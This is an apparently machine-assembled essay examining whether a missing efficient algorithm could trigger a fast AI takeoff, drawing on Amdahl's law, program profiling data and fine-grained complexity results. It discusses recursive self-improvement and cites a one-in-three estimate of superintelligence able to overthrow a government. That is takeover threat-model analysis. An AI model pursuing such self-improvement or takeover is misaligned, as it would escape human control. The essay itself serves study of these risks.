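# Algorithmic bottlenecks: how concentrated they are and what that implies for the speed of AI takeoff

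## The question and the concepts it needs

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as putting a list in order or finding the shortest route between two towns. Two algorithms can give the same answer but need very different amounts of computation, and occasionally someone finds one that makes a previously hopeless computation easily feasible. Better algorithms are one of the main sources of progress in artificial intelligence, along with more computer chips and more data. How abruptly AI could improve therefore depends in part on whether developers still use a poor algorithm for some important step, and on how much would change if someone found a good one.

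In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that AI would transform the world gradually, because people learn to build a slightly worse version of a thing before they build the thing itself. He posted a summary on the forum LessWrong, listed the arguments he had heard for a sudden change, and asked readers to state them better. One of these arguments was that powerful AI depends on some "secret sauce", an ingredient without which weaker systems are of little use.

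A commenter made that idea more concrete by suggesting that people may be solving certain problems "in the wrong complexity class", with algorithms that require far too much additional computation as the problem gets bigger. Discovering a good algorithm then produces a jump in performance, which can grow into a fast takeoff if AI is already close to improving itself. On this account, a believer in fast takeoff only has to assume that the last crucial sub-problem on the way to self-improvement is being solved with such an inefficient algorithm until somebody finds a good one. The change would be faster still if the computers needed to exploit the new algorithm already existed.

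Christiano asked for examples, since he knew of none with significant economic impact. He wrote that his view would probably change a lot if such jumps were common, and that even one would make him somewhat more sympathetic. The commenter named a few tentative candidates but conceded that big jumps are rare for problems many people care about. Once an algorithm is close to the best possible, no large gain remains, so most problems will see at most one or two such jumps in history. The commenter expected more of them among obscure problems, some of which are obscure because there is no fast solution to build on.

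### Growth rates and constant factors

A sub-problem is a problem that a larger computation or research process has to solve to reach its result. For example, a delivery company planning its routes has to find the shortest path between each pair of stops before it can choose the order of the stops.

Computer scientists compare algorithms by their growth rate, which is how the number of steps rises with n, the size of the input. The commenter used "complexity class" to mean this growth rate, which is common, though strictly the term means a set of problems. The table gives step counts for three growth rates, with logarithms to base 2.

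| Input size n | n log n | n squared | 2 to the n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 1,000 | about 10,000 | 1 million | about 10^301 |
| 1,000,000 | about 20 million | 1 trillion | about 10^301,030 |

At a billion steps per second, a computer can process a million items in a fiftieth of a second with an algorithm that needs n log n steps, and in about 17 minutes with one that needs n squared. With 2 to the n steps, even a hundred items would take about 40 trillion years. Moving from n squared to n log n cuts the number of steps by a factor of three at ten items and fifty thousand at a million. Ordinary tuning might make a program 20% faster, but that gain stays the same at every size.

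Growth rates leave out the constant factor, the fixed multiplier in front of the formula. Suppose a new algorithm takes 100 n log n steps to process n items and the old one takes n². At ten items the new one is 33 times slower. They are equally fast at about a thousand items, and at a million the new one is 500 times faster. Whether the discovery matters depends on the sizes people work with, and a celebrated theoretical advance can be of no use at any of them.

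There are also limits on what anyone, however intelligent, can discover. No method that sorts n items by comparing them can use fewer than roughly n log n comparisons in general. For many scheduling and routing problems, most computer scientists expect that no algorithm can find the exact best answer in every case without taking exponential time, although existing software handles many practical cases well. A jump is possible only where a gap remains between the best known algorithm and the best possible one.

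Gradual progress in quality can also cause a sudden drop in running time. Suppose a fast algorithm guarantees an answer within 16% of the best possible, but a customer requires 15% and so has to use a much slower method. A small improvement in the guarantee would let the customer switch to the fast algorithm. The customer's running time would then drop sharply, though a researcher tracking the guarantee would see nothing unusual.

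### Takeoff and recursive self-improvement

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* classified takeoffs by duration. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Ajeya Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, calls the time from human-level AI to superintelligence the classic measure of takeoff speed, but finds both end points hard to define. It is hard to specify how far beyond human ability a system must be without naming things it can do in the world.

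Christiano instead used economic growth to measure takeoff speed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the recent pace of the world economy. By this test, a takeoff is fast if output doubles in one year without an earlier four-year doubling. Christiano gave this about a one-in-three chance.

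The same history can fall into different categories under the two definitions. Suppose AI reaches human level in an economy still growing at 3% a year, becomes superintelligent 18 months later, and doubles world output in the year after that. This is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale and a fast one on Christiano's. Suppose instead that output doubles in eight years, then again in four, two and one. This is a slow takeoff on Christiano's scale, even though output grows sixteenfold in fifteen years.

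"Slow" is a poor word for such a future. In the 2018 discussion, Christiano expected only months between AI that is better than humans at everything and runaway growth. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because newcomers hear "slow" and assume that powerful AI is far away. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports his more recent estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development down.

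The textbook chapter *Takeoff* also distinguishes the speed of progress from its continuity. Progress can be very fast but follow a smooth, predictable curve, or it can be slow on average but come in jumps. A missing algorithm is a reason to expect a jump. Speed could instead come from recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea of that loop to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines the term strictly, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet." Weaker forms of the loop already operate. Patel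 (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recounts that the evaluation group METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because it used AI in research. Salvaggio objects that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, which makes the estimate hard for outsiders to check.

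People who disagree about the speed of takeoff often agree that there will be a feedback loop. Planned Obsolescence traces their disagreement to what the loop must include. Those who expect a fast takeoff think automating AI research is enough, and that vastly superhuman systems will follow within months. Those who expect a slower one think machines must also automate the physical side of producing AI, which will take years.

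### Where a bottleneck enters

Bostrom summed up the dynamics of takeoff in one relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power (O) is the effort that goes into improving the system, from its human developers and, increasingly, from the system itself. Recalcitrance (R) is how strongly the system resists improvement. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) writes the growth of intelligence (I) as dI/dt = O/R and works out two cases with O = aI + b, where aI is the system's own effort and b is the effort from outsiders. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R rises in proportion to intelligence, growth eventually becomes linear. R could rise this way if researchers make the easy discoveries first and then have to search longer for each new one.

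A bottleneck is the step that currently limits the speed or size of the whole. While it remains, effort on the other steps achieves little, so recalcitrance is high. A good algorithm for that step lowers recalcitrance, at least until another step becomes the limit. Bostrom thought the recalcitrance of AI algorithms was hard to judge, but that it could be very low if one last insight arrives when much else is ready.

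The effect of a discovery depends greatly on whether it raises intelligence (I) once or lowers recalcitrance (R) permanently. In the exponential case, where outside effort is small and intelligence doubles every year, a discovery that multiplies intelligence by ten delivers about 3.3 years of progress at once, after which intelligence again doubles once a year. A discovery that permanently cuts recalcitrance to a tenth shortens the doubling time to about five weeks. The commenter's scenario requires either something closer to the permanent cut or a single jump large enough to carry AI most of the way by itself.

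The relation organises the argument, but nobody can use it to forecast. As Benthall points out, Bostrom gave no units for any of its three quantities. Benthall also argues, using prediction as his test case, that an AI cannot improve very far by changing its own algorithms. Calculations cannot be more accurate than perfect or run faster than the hardware allows, and better data has to come from the outside world. These limits are real, but they do not determine how far an AI can improve before reaching them. For example, an algorithm can run on the fastest chip in existence and still take a million times more steps than it needs to.

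### Three kinds of concentration

When people describe progress as "concentrated" in a few algorithms, they may mean any of three things. One part of a computation may use most of the computing resources. Many problems may share the same part. Or a few discoveries may account for most of the progress in a field.

None of these implies the others. A weather service could spend nine-tenths of its computing time on a routine that nobody outside meteorology uses. Many programs sort data, but sorting may take one percent of the time in each. And in a field whose computations have no dominant step, most progress can still come from three or four discoveries if each one replaced the whole method.

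The commenter's scenario depends on one part dominating the computation, which here means the entire process of AI research, including experiments and training runs as well as code. The more problems share that part, the more widely a gain would spread. But a sub-problem that turns up everywhere also attracts many people trying to improve it, and they have probably made the big gains already. The history of discoveries is mainly useful for estimating how often jumps happen.

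A fast takeoff does not require concentration of any kind, so it could happen even if no decisive algorithm is missing. Patel expects AI to speed up AI research by persistently combining many existing ideas and collecting many modest gains, and he thinks this could compress an enormous amount of progress into one year.

### The conditions for a fast takeoff by this route

The scenario depends on at least six conditions, although the commenter presented it as resting on a single assumption. Some of these conditions tend to hold together. For example, a sub-problem that few people have studied is more likely both to have a much better algorithm and to have it arrive all at once. But a better algorithm for one sub-problem would cause a fast takeoff only if all six conditions held.

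1. A single sub-problem holds back AI development as a whole, so that improving the other steps brings little.

2. A far better algorithm for that sub-problem exists. Where known methods are already near the theoretical limit, there is nothing large left to find.

3. The improvement arrives late and in one piece. If researchers find a string of partial improvements, or find the good algorithm long before AI can do research, the gain becomes part of the ordinary trend. Christiano's general argument that cruder versions come first bears most directly on this condition.

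4. The gain is large at the sizes AI developers work with, on machines they already have. *Takeoff* uses the term "hardware overhang" for a situation in which enough computing hardware exists to run many powerful systems before anyone has written the software. Without an overhang, developers may have to build data centers before they can exploit the discovery.

5. No other bottleneck takes over soon afterwards. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom and Doom 1*, turns this into a challenge to the gradual view: anyone who expects a smooth takeoff has to name some ingredient that is slow to supply, and that holds AI short of superintelligence without preventing impressive progress towards it. He cannot see what it would be.

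6. The gain feeds back into research strongly enough to keep progress accelerating. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine whether better software alone could sustain such a loop. The answer turns on how quickly new improvements become harder to find, whether discovering them takes ever more computing power for experiments, and how long it takes to train each new system.

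## What a computation gains when its slowest part is replaced

A better algorithm for one step of a computation can save at most the time spent on that step. Suppose a program runs for an hour and spends six minutes sorting. If sorting became instant, the program would still take 54 minutes.

### Amdahl's law

Let the original computation take one unit of time, and let f be the fraction that goes into the part someone wants to improve. The rest takes 1 − f and stays as it is. If a new algorithm makes the part s times faster, the part takes f/s and the new total is (1 − f) + f/s. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speedup of the whole:

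speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows without limit, f/s approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − f), so no algorithm for that part can speed up the whole computation by more than this factor.

| Share of time, f | Speedup if the part is 10 times faster | Speedup if the part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 100 |

If the slowest part of a computation takes half the total time, making that part ten times faster makes the whole computation about 1.8 times faster, and even a millionfold improvement only about doubles its speed. If the part takes 99% of the time, a tenfold improvement makes the whole computation about 9 times faster, and a millionfold improvement makes it almost 100 times faster. Replacing one part can make a computation a thousand times faster only if that part takes at least 99.9% of the time.

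Programmers call this Amdahl's law, although the paper behind it, Amdahl (1967), contains no equations. Amdahl, then an engineer at IBM, argued against computers made of many processors working side by side. He reported that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs went into managing data, and that this share had barely changed in ten years. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve the share, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Extra processors could not speed up this "housekeeping" because it had to happen in sequence, so he put the limit at five to seven times the speed of a single processor. The law's formula gives a similar range, since halving 40% leaves 20% and a ceiling of 5, while cutting it to a third leaves about 13% and a ceiling of 7.5.

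Removing one bottleneck exposes another. Suppose a 100-minute simulation spends 90 minutes calculating forces, 8 reading and writing data, and 2 checking the results. If a new algorithm makes the force calculation 100 times faster, the run takes 10.9 minutes, making the whole simulation 9.2 times faster. Reading and writing data now takes 73% of the time. Making that step 10 times faster cuts the run to 3.7 minutes, a further 2.9-fold speedup, and checking the results then takes more than half the time. The same logic applies to AI research, where faster coding may leave people waiting for experiments.

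Amdahl said of the bottlenecks that remain at any given time, "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks." He added that engineers had still overcome one obstacle after another. A long run of such successes looks like steady progress to an outside observer, even if each one sharply improved a single component.

### Where real programs spend their time

The best-known early measurements come from the computer scientist Donald Knuth. In the summer of 1970, he, about a dozen students and some people from the software industry spent three months studying programs in FORTRAN, a language for scientific computing. In *An empirical study of FORTRAN programs*, Knuth (1971) concluded that programmers should routinely keep a "profile" of each program, a table of how often each statement runs.

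*Performance Evaluation of High-Level Language Systems* (Leverett, 1977) describes how Knuth's study worked. Knuth wanted programs typical of a computer centre's whole load, so he searched wastebaskets and recycling bins, among other methods, though many of the programs he found there did not compile. One tool counted how often each statement ran. Another interrupted the running program at intervals and recorded where it was, which showed how its time was divided. The results could differ considerably. One program spent 70% of its time in two system routines that formatted input and output, though the lines calling those routines made up a much smaller share of the statements executed.

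Programmers often repeat a "90/10 rule" that 90% of the time goes into 10% of the code. Derek Jones (2004), in a post on a compiler forum, suspected that the rule was an urban legend. One of Knuth's examples does reach 90%, but many are around 50% and a few around 70%. Knuth's own summaries were more careful. He wrote in 1974 that "most of the running time" was concentrated in about 3% of the source text (quoted in *Premature optimisation*, 2019). Bentley's *Programming Pearls* (1985) prints a shorter version from him, which says that a few percent of the code typically accounts for over half the time. Both statements exclude programs that mostly wait for input and output.

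The famous 3% figure describes how little code a programmer has to rewrite, but the possible gain depends on how much of the running time that code uses. A hot spot (a small piece of code that uses a large share of the time) allows at most a twofold speedup if its share is 50%, a 3.3-fold one at 70% and a tenfold one at 90%. On Jones's reading, most of Knuth's programs would therefore have run two or three times as fast if their hot spot had taken no time. Jones also pointed to a 2003 paper by Suresh, Mohanty and colleagues, who found that 20% of the code used 88% of the time. That would allow about an eightfold speedup, but a fifth of a program may well contain many separate steps, each needing its own improvement.

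Scientific programs are perhaps the most favourable case. *Unrolling Loops in FORTRAN* (Dongarra and Hinds, 1979) repeats the 3% figure as a frequent observation and adds that the critical code is often one or a few short inner loops. Its example is the scalar product, which multiplies matching entries in two lists of numbers and adds up the results. The paper's remedy is to repeat the body of the loop so that the computer spends less time counting and jumping, but this improves only the constant factor.

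Knuth also warned in his 1974 paper that programmers who start to measure find that "their intuitive guesses fail" about which parts are critical (quoted in *Revisiting Knuth's "Premature Optimization" Paper*, 2025). He wanted every compiler to report automatically which parts take longest to run. If people misjudge the bottleneck in programs they wrote themselves, it seems sensible to treat with caution any hunch about which step holds back a whole field of research.

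### Programs with no hot spot left

Google's data centers present a very different picture. *Profiling a warehouse-scale computer* (Darago, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2015) sampled live work on more than 20,000 machines over three years, covering thousands of applications. Svilen Kanev, who worked on the study, describes it at greater length in his doctoral thesis, *Efficiency in warehouse-scale computers* (2016). He found that the busiest program used about 10% of processor time and that the top 50 together used about 60%, down from 80% three years earlier.

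The time was spread just as thinly inside some programs. In one of Google's search programs, the busiest function took 6.3% of the time, and the busiest 353 together took 80%. By Amdahl's law, an instantaneous version of the busiest function would make the program 7% faster. Making the program five times faster this way would require instantaneous versions of all 353. Kanev contrasts this with a data analysis program from CloudSuite, a set of test programs for data centers, where three functions take 65% of the time.

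Kanev's explanation is that Google's programs are already well optimized. Suppose a program has one part that takes 90 minutes and ten parts that take one minute each. Engineers would naturally work on the long part first. If they cut it to one minute, the program becomes about nine times faster. It then has eleven equal parts, and even an algorithm that did one of them in no time would make the program only 10% faster. A flat profile may thus be what remains after the large speedups.

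Once hot spots are gone, engineers can still look for routines that many programs share. Kanev found that six kinds of low-level work, such as compressing data, allocating memory and sending requests between machines, took 22 to 27% of processor time across Google's fleet. He calls this work the "datacenter tax". Eliminating it would make the fleet at most 1.4 times faster, although a few services spend nearly all their time on it and would gain far more. A fleet-wide gain of this size is worth a lot of money to Google, as was the speedup its AlphaEvolve system found for a routine used in training AI models, but it would not start a fast takeoff.

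But a profile divides time among a program's existing functions, and a new method could make hundreds of them unnecessary at once. If someone found a completely different way to rank search results, the old program's flat profile would not limit the gain. Kanev also measured ordinary server processors running C++ code, so his figures cannot establish how concentrated the time is in AI training on specialized chips.

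### Larger inputs change the shares

Amdahl's law is exact, but people usually measure f, the slow part's share of the running time, in one run at one input size. If the slow part's running time grows faster than the rest, f rises toward 1 as the input grows.

Suppose a program first compares every item with every other, in n² steps, and then processes each of the n items in 1,000 steps. The comparison takes n/(n + 1,000) of the total steps. Someone then replaces the comparison with a method that needs n log₂ n steps.

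| Number of items | Share of the comparison before | Speedup of the whole program |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 2 |
| 100,000 | 99% | 99 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 981 |

A programmer who profiled this program on a hundred items would find that the slowest part took only 9% of the running time, and would look elsewhere for savings. On a million items, replacing that part makes the program nearly a thousand times faster. Similarly, Justin Rattner of Intel wrote in a note to the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper that the sequential share of a parallel computer's work can become negligible on larger problems, so very large numbers of processors remain efficient.

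The bottom row of the table can mislead, because it compares the two methods on a million items, which few people would have tried to process with the old one. With a budget of two million steps, a user could process 1,000 items before the discovery and can process about 1,980 after it. The gain is small because the 1,000 steps of processing per item now use up nearly the whole budget. With a trillion steps, the number rises from about a million items to 970 million. A better growth rate therefore most helps those who already have the most computing power, provided they have a use for larger inputs.

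A part's share of the running time can also shrink as the input grows. Making the item-by-item processing instantaneous would double the program's speed at 1,000 items but increase it by only 0.1% at a million.

### When a part becomes fast enough

A speedup factor also leaves out what people do with the time they save. Often they only need a computation to finish by a deadline, and a method that misses it is useless to them.

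In *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth gives several examples from his earlier work, including two programs that he sped up without needing to improve how their running time grew with input size. One was a company's recommendation algorithm, which gave excellent results but took about a second. He rewrote it in C, a language that produces fast machine code, and it then ran in under ten milliseconds, too short a delay for a visitor to the web page to notice. The other was a simulation of a biochemical oscillator that he worked on as a student. His professor advised him to book time on a supercomputer, but he instead spent three days rewriting the program, which made it about a hundred times faster. His laptop could then produce usable statistics in an hour.

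*A Case Study in Efficiency* (1983) describes much smaller speedups. A data processing program went from fifteen hours to five, a text processing program from fifteen minutes to seven, and a graphics program from eight minutes to three and a half. The staff saved more time than these factors of two and three suggest, as some tasks that had taken a whole day now took an hour. The microcomputer for the new system also cost less than a year's data processing bills under the old one.

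Crossing a threshold can also change demand. An engineer whose simulation takes ten hours tests one design overnight. If it takes six minutes, she can test fifty in a day and use each result to choose the next design. Amdahl's law gives the speedup of a single run but does not account for this change in how she works.

A large speedup may also change nothing. Once a page loads without a noticeable delay, making its recommendation algorithm another hundred times faster doesn't help the visitor. So the size of a speedup is a poor guide to its consequences unless one also knows how close people were to being able to do something new. For a fast takeoff, the threshold that matters would be the point at which some decisive AI ability first becomes practical, and profiling today's programs does little to predict it.

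### How inefficient neglected code can be

Wentworth's more striking examples are algorithms whose running time grows faster than necessary. He describes a routine in scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, that counted how often each pair of words occurred in matching French and English sentences. It searched the entire collection of sentences for every possible pair of words. With 30,000 words in each language and 100,000 sentence pairs, this takes about 90 trillion operations. If each sentence has ten words, a sentence pair contains only a hundred word pairs, so going through the sentences once and counting the pairs actually present takes about 10 million operations, nine million times fewer. The new version, which also stored the counts more compactly, took under a second, while the original would not have finished before his class assignment was due.

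He reports speedups of more than a thousandfold in two other scikit-learn routines. A paper from Facebook described an algorithm for estimating how close people are to their friends that took on the order of n⁴ steps, and he reduced it to n². For someone with 500 friends, this is a factor of about 250,000. He considers database queries the most common case. Adding an index, a structure that lets the database find a record without reading the whole table, often makes a query thousands of times faster.

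Wentworth concludes from experiences like these that a better growth rate, if it helps in practice at all, tends to make a computation at least a thousand times faster. The examples do show that popular code can be extremely inefficient. A commenter on the post suggested a plausible reason, which is that faster computers allowed programmers to be careless.

However, the stories are weak evidence of how common such gaps are, and Wentworth himself says they do not justify high confidence. They are one engineer's recollections, and people remember dramatic successes. He does not say how many routines he examined and found to be fine. Some of the largest figures are ratios of operation counts, which can differ from measured times. Most of the fixes applied methods that specialists already knew, while the fast-takeoff scenario requires an algorithm that nobody has found. Fixing a slow routine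 on the first look mainly shows that nobody had looked hard before. The main computations in AI training are less likely to have been neglected, because each run is expensive and many skilled people look for savings.

Two of Wentworth's examples count somewhat against that reply. He says many developers spend much of their working time looking for slow database queries and never run out of them, though this may only be because their colleagues keep writing new ones. The other example is harder to dismiss. Many simulations and machine learning problems require inverting a matrix, a table of numbers, which takes far less computation if most of the entries are zero. Some of the problems Wentworth met had matrices with few zeros but could be converted into equivalent problems whose matrices had many. Converting them let him handle a company's entire database instead of about a thousand data points.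 He thought most programmers reading his post had probably never heard of the technique, so people looking for ways to speed up their code could well miss an improvement of this kind.

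## Sub-problems that many problems share

A faster compression routine helps every program that calls it. Problems can also share a slow step in a less obvious way. For example, a big enough improvement in finding the shortest routes in a road network would also speed up comparing two RNA molecules, and vice versa. Computer scientists establish such links with reductions, which are methods for solving one problem using a solver for another. A reduction is useful when translating between the two problems takes little computation.

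### A reduction, step by step

Suppose a programmer wants to know whether any three of a website's 10,000 members are all friends with each other. Checking every trio would mean checking about 167 billion of them. The programmer can instead turn the question into a matrix multiplication.

1. Make a table A with a row and a column for each member. Write 1 where two members are friends and 0 everywhere else.

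2. Multiply A by itself. The entry for members i and j is the sum of A[i,k] × A[k,j] over all members k. Each term is 1 only if k is a friend of both, so the entry counts the friends that i and j have in common.

3. Look for two friends whose entry is at least 1. Together with a common friend, they form a trio.

If Ann, Ben and Cal are all friends and Dee is friends only with Cal, the entry for Ann and Ben is 1 because Cal is friends with both. Ann and Ben are also friends with each other, so the method has found a trio. The entry for Ann and Dee is also 1, but they are not friends, so they don't form a trio with Cal.

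Making and searching the tables takes about n² steps, so nearly all the work is in the multiplication. The school method of multiplying matrices takes about n³ steps, which is no faster than checking trios. But any faster method would also speed up the search for trios, even if its inventor didn't know about that problem.

A faster way to multiply matrices would also speed up many other tasks. Solving systems of linear equations, computing determinants and working out which points of a network are reachable from which others (the network's "closure") can all be done about as quickly as matrix multiplication, so its exponent carries over to them. OpenAI put that exponent at exactly 9/4 in a preprint of November 2026, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The exponent also affects the search for larger groups of mutual friends.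 Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, gives the exponent for groups of k as k/3 times that of matrix multiplication. For groups of twelve, lowering the matrix exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 cuts the running time from about n^9.5 to n^9.

A reduction works in only one direction. The one above shows that finding trios is at most about as hard as multiplying matrices, but it doesn't show how to turn a faster algorithm for finding trios into a faster one for multiplying matrices. When reductions run in both directions, the problems form a cluster, and a large enough speedup on any one of them speeds up all the others.

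### NP-complete problems

The most famous cluster lies inside NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size. One member is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition requires at least one of three variables to have a specified value. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability problems of this kind. Researchers have since found that many scheduling, packing and routing problems share this property, and they call such problems NP-complete.

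A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists. In November, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow still listed the question among AI's unsolved problems in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, but none brought this question closer to an answer, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026).

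Smaller speedups for one problem often do not carry over to other problems that can be translated into it. For decades researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm without human input. But as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), these algorithms do not speed up the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through n cities), because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

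Suppose, for illustration, that a 3-SAT solver needed only 2^(m^0.9) steps for m variables, far fewer than the new algorithms need, and that translating a routing problem with n cities into a 3-SAT formula produced n² variables. With 100 cities, the formula would have 10,000 variables and the solver would need about 2^4,000 steps. Existing methods that solve the routing problem directly need roughly 2^100, so even this much faster solver would not help with routing.

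### Quadratic and cubic barriers

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use. One that takes n³ steps needs 10^18 steps to process a million items, which is about 30 years at a billion steps per second. Fine-grained complexity studies whether such exponents can be lowered, using reductions that turn a lower exponent for one problem into a lower exponent for another.

One well-known cluster of related problems centres on all-pairs shortest paths, which means finding the shortest route between every two points of a network. The textbook methods take n³ steps for n points. In 2010 Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams showed that several other problems, including finding the second-shortest route between two points, are equivalent to it under subcubic reductions. This means that if one of these problems has an algorithm that takes n^(3−ε) steps, for some fixed ε above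 zero, they all do. Later work added more problems, such as finding the most central point of a network and measuring the difference between two tree-shaped structures, which biologists do to compare RNA.

A second cluster centres on 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three of n given numbers add up to zero. The usual method takes n² steps. Bill Gasarch counted about 15 to 20 equivalent problems in each cluster in notes from about 2024, which he published in the Computational Complexity blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026).

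In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented an algorithm, discovered by Claude, that broke both barriers. It solves 3SUM in n^1.9992 steps and all-pairs shortest paths in n^2.9995. Researchers had already reduced both problems to deciding, for each link in a network, whether it belongs to a triangle, a problem similar to the friendship example. Ordinary matrix multiplication fills in the whole table, including the entries for unlinked pairs. The new algorithm skips most of the work that only those entries require. It needs a network in which one of three groups of points is much smaller than the other two, and most of the known reductions need only slight changes to produce such networks.

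The existing reductions then extend the speedup to dozens of problems, including both clusters and the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit a weight limit. This is perhaps the clearest known case of one discovery improving many computations at once, but the improvement is tiny. Going from n² to n^1.9992 saves less than 2% at a billion numbers, and the saving reaches a factor of two only at about 10^376 numbers. These figures ignore the constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous". Within days, contributors to Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, had lowered the 3SUM exponent to 1.962, which would be 2.2 times faster than n² at a billion numbers, again ignoring constant factors.

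Problems linked to 3SUM in only one direction did not get faster. For example, a program that finds three points on a line among n points in a plane can also solve 3SUM, so researchers had considered the geometric problem at least as hard. A faster 3SUM algorithm removes that reason for thinking the geometric problem is hard, but it does not speed up the search for the three points.

Edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one string of text into another, is in a similar position. Its quadratic barrier rested on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that satisfiability with long enough conditions takes nearly as many steps as trying all 2^n combinations. The October algorithms refuted this hypothesis too, yet edit distance still takes about n² steps. The argument for the barrier used an intermediate problem called Orthogonal Vectors, which asks whether two of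 n lists of zeros and ones have no 1 in the same position. Chukhin notes that the new satisfiability algorithms are not known to help with Orthogonal Vectors, so the conjecture that this problem takes about n² steps can still support the barrier. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) derives the barrier from a different hypothesis about satisfiability, which Fang, Li and colleagues had proposed.

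| Problem | Expected barrier | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any NP-complete problem | No polynomial-time algorithm | Open |
| 3-SAT | 2^(cn) for some c above 0 | Broken in October |
| All-pairs shortest paths | n³ | Broken in October, at n^2.9995 |
| 3SUM | n² | Broken in October, at n^1.9992 and then n^1.962 |
| Orthogonal Vectors | n² | Open |

More changes are likely. Judging by its title, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refutes another of the field's conjectures. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports a simpler refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis only a month after the original ones.

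### How much the failed attempts prove

If twenty teams fail to speed up twenty equivalent problems, they have in effect made twenty attempts at the same problem. This is another reason to doubt that a widely shared sub-problem still has an easy improvement left. Gasarch cites failed attempts as one reason to believe that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm. He is more persuaded by the fact that such an algorithm would make every problem in NP easy. He had no comparable argument for 3SUM, because nobody has proved a theorem like Cook and Levin's for it.

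The events of October weaken the argument from failure. The 3SUM barrier had stood for decades, but the algorithm that broke it builds on an algebraic identity from 1981 and a matrix multiplication method from 1982. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried a similar approach with other identities, without success. Attempts by people with the same training and favourite tools are not independent. A proof of equivalence may also discourage further attempts, since a researcher who learns that her problem is as hard as all-pairs shortest paths has good reason to work on something else.

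Existing proofs of hardness don't rule out a huge jump on most of these problems. Researchers had proved that all-pairs shortest paths needs n³ operations if a program may only add numbers and take minimums. The new algorithm avoids this limit by converting the problem into counting triangles, where it can also multiply and subtract. Very little is known about the limits of unrestricted computation. Chukhin points out that nobody has even proved that some problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than the input.

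So far, however, breaking these barriers has improved the theory but has not produced faster programs. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider) shows that even the best version of OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm just tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many consequences of the old hypothesis still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990 that the new algorithms do not contradict.

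### Worst cases and approximate answers

The clusters above concern exact answers to the hardest inputs, but people often have easier inputs and can accept approximate answers. Practical satisfiability solvers exploit structure in the formulas they are given, and Fortnow expects no version of the new 3-SAT algorithm will ever beat them. He also finds it hard to name a real-world task, other than breaking codes, that still needs a fast algorithm for all of NP.

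Settling for an approximate answer can help even more. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports that finding the exact shortest tour of one set of 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. A method that guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes. But only about a fifth of the 118 problems surveyed had gained a significantly better growth rate from approximation. Among the surveyed problems at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, between a quarter and a third had a polynomial-time approximation.

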